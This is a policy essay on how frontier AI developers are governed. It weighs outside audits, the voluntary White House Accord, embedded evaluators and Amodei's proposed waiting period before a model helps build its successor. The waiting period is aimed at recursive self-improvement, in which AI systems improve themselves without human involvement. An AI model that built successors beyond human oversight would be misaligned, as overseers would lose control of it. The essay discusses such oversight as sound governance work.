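#### Proposals for outside audits

Illinois SB 315 calls for yearly independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. Yearly audits may be too infrequent for policies that change several times a year. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an auditor would first have to establish which rules applied on which day.

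Two Californian bills dealt with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would reward developers for accepting scrutiny but weaken liability, and the certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help developers find an auditor, but it wouldn't ensure that the auditor sees everything relevant.

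### Common promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Unlike a company's own policy, it covers several of the main rivals at once. But it has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only criticism if the breach becomes known.

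Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could make breaches easier to discover. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see decisions as the company makes them, whereas the outside researchers who studied the July attack could not examine why staff had let the test continue on 27 June. The evaluator could also confirm that a delay in training happened.

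A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or ask them to leave. Evaluators who work alongside the company's staff for months may come to share the staff's views. They will be more useful if someone other than the company pays them and they can publish their objections without its permission.

### Amodei's proposal for a common speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, one of five principles he proposed on 30 November, the day he announced the training delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists the others: compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and audits, a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor, and a power to block models whose safeguards don't match their abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the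 risk assessments would also be required when a company starts to train an advanced model or use it internally, which would close the gap for unreleased models.

The waiting period is the most specific of these limits. Amodei fears *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, the company won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable, but may use it for safety research. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

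If each generation of models has to wait before it can help build the next, the wait limits the number of generations a year, however fast the research becomes. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. The voluntary version gives people some time to study each model but hardly limits how quickly new generations follow.

A regulator can count days more easily than it can measure a model's abilities. But someone still has to decide which models advance the state of the art and what counts as safety research. Better tools for finding errors in a model's behaviour, for example, might also help make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic currently makes this distinction itself.

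### Whether common limits hold better

Anthropic said it dropped its pledge partly because rivals might not follow, which is good evidence that competition weakens the limits companies set for themselves. On 30 November OpenAI also called for common rules requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before each new level of capability, partly to keep careful companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. Both companies might benefit from rules that slow their competitors, but their argument also fits the history of the market access rule, which required checks of every broker and so removed the advantage of skipping them.

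Existing AI laws do not yet provide a comparable test. The state laws mainly require disclosure, whereas the rule for brokers required an automatic check. The EU's rules for the most powerful models require more than the state laws, but the Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers only in August 2026.

Common limits would also leave some of Anthropic's problems unsolved. If the company can't tell whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, a regulator with the same tests can't either. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a rough indication of the model's intelligence. Companies could compare their models' perplexity, but OpenAI accepts that such measures don't show whether people can control a model. As with JPMorgan's value at risk, limiting a convenient number may not limit the harm.

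#### Rivals in other countries

A US law would not bind a Chinese developer that stays out of the American market. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 75-day wait delayed each generation of US models by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after three generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because companies can do other work during the wait and Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Still, a long wait would be much easier to defend if China imposed one too.

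The EU can partly avoid this problem, since its Act applies to any developer that offers a model there, wherever it is based. But a developer can withhold its model from Europe, and an accident elsewhere could still harm Europeans.

#### Who writes the rules

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also worries that Amodei gives little attention to controlling the officials who could stop a model. The risk to newcomers is smaller when a law exempts companies below a revenue threshold, as the state laws largely do. But the leading companies can also persuade legislators to require only what those companies already do, and such a law wouldn't make them any safer, even though it wouldn't exclude newcomers.

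In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi criticizes Anthropic's hope that rivals will copy its good practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, and thinks its race to build more capable AI encourages others to race too. If he is right, a law based on the best current practice would still be inadequate.

### The case for firm-chosen limits

Developers usually know more about their models than legislators do, and they can act on that knowledge sooner. OpenAI introduced the new monitoring and its stricter rule for pausing suspicious activity within a month of discovering its part in the July attack. The EU has meanwhile postponed its main rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. A detailed law written in 2023, when AI models mostly answered questions in a chat window, would probably have contained little about agents sharing a message board.

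Voluntary policies can also spread. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. The policy also led Anthropic to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so at reasonable cost, which may be why it kept this part of the policy in 2026 but dropped the pledge to pause.

Laws can make use of this knowledge without specifying every safeguard. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the waiting period without new legislation. According to Mynavi News, he also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Liability would give companies a reason to add safeguards legislators had not thought of, at least against harms they could afford to pay for.

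A company may need to tighten a limit quickly, but loosening one quickly is riskier. A law could therefore let a developer tighten its policy at once but require, say, 60 days' notice before it loosens anything important, which would give embedded evaluators time to object. Under SB 53, a developer can change its policy first and explain the change up to 30 days later.
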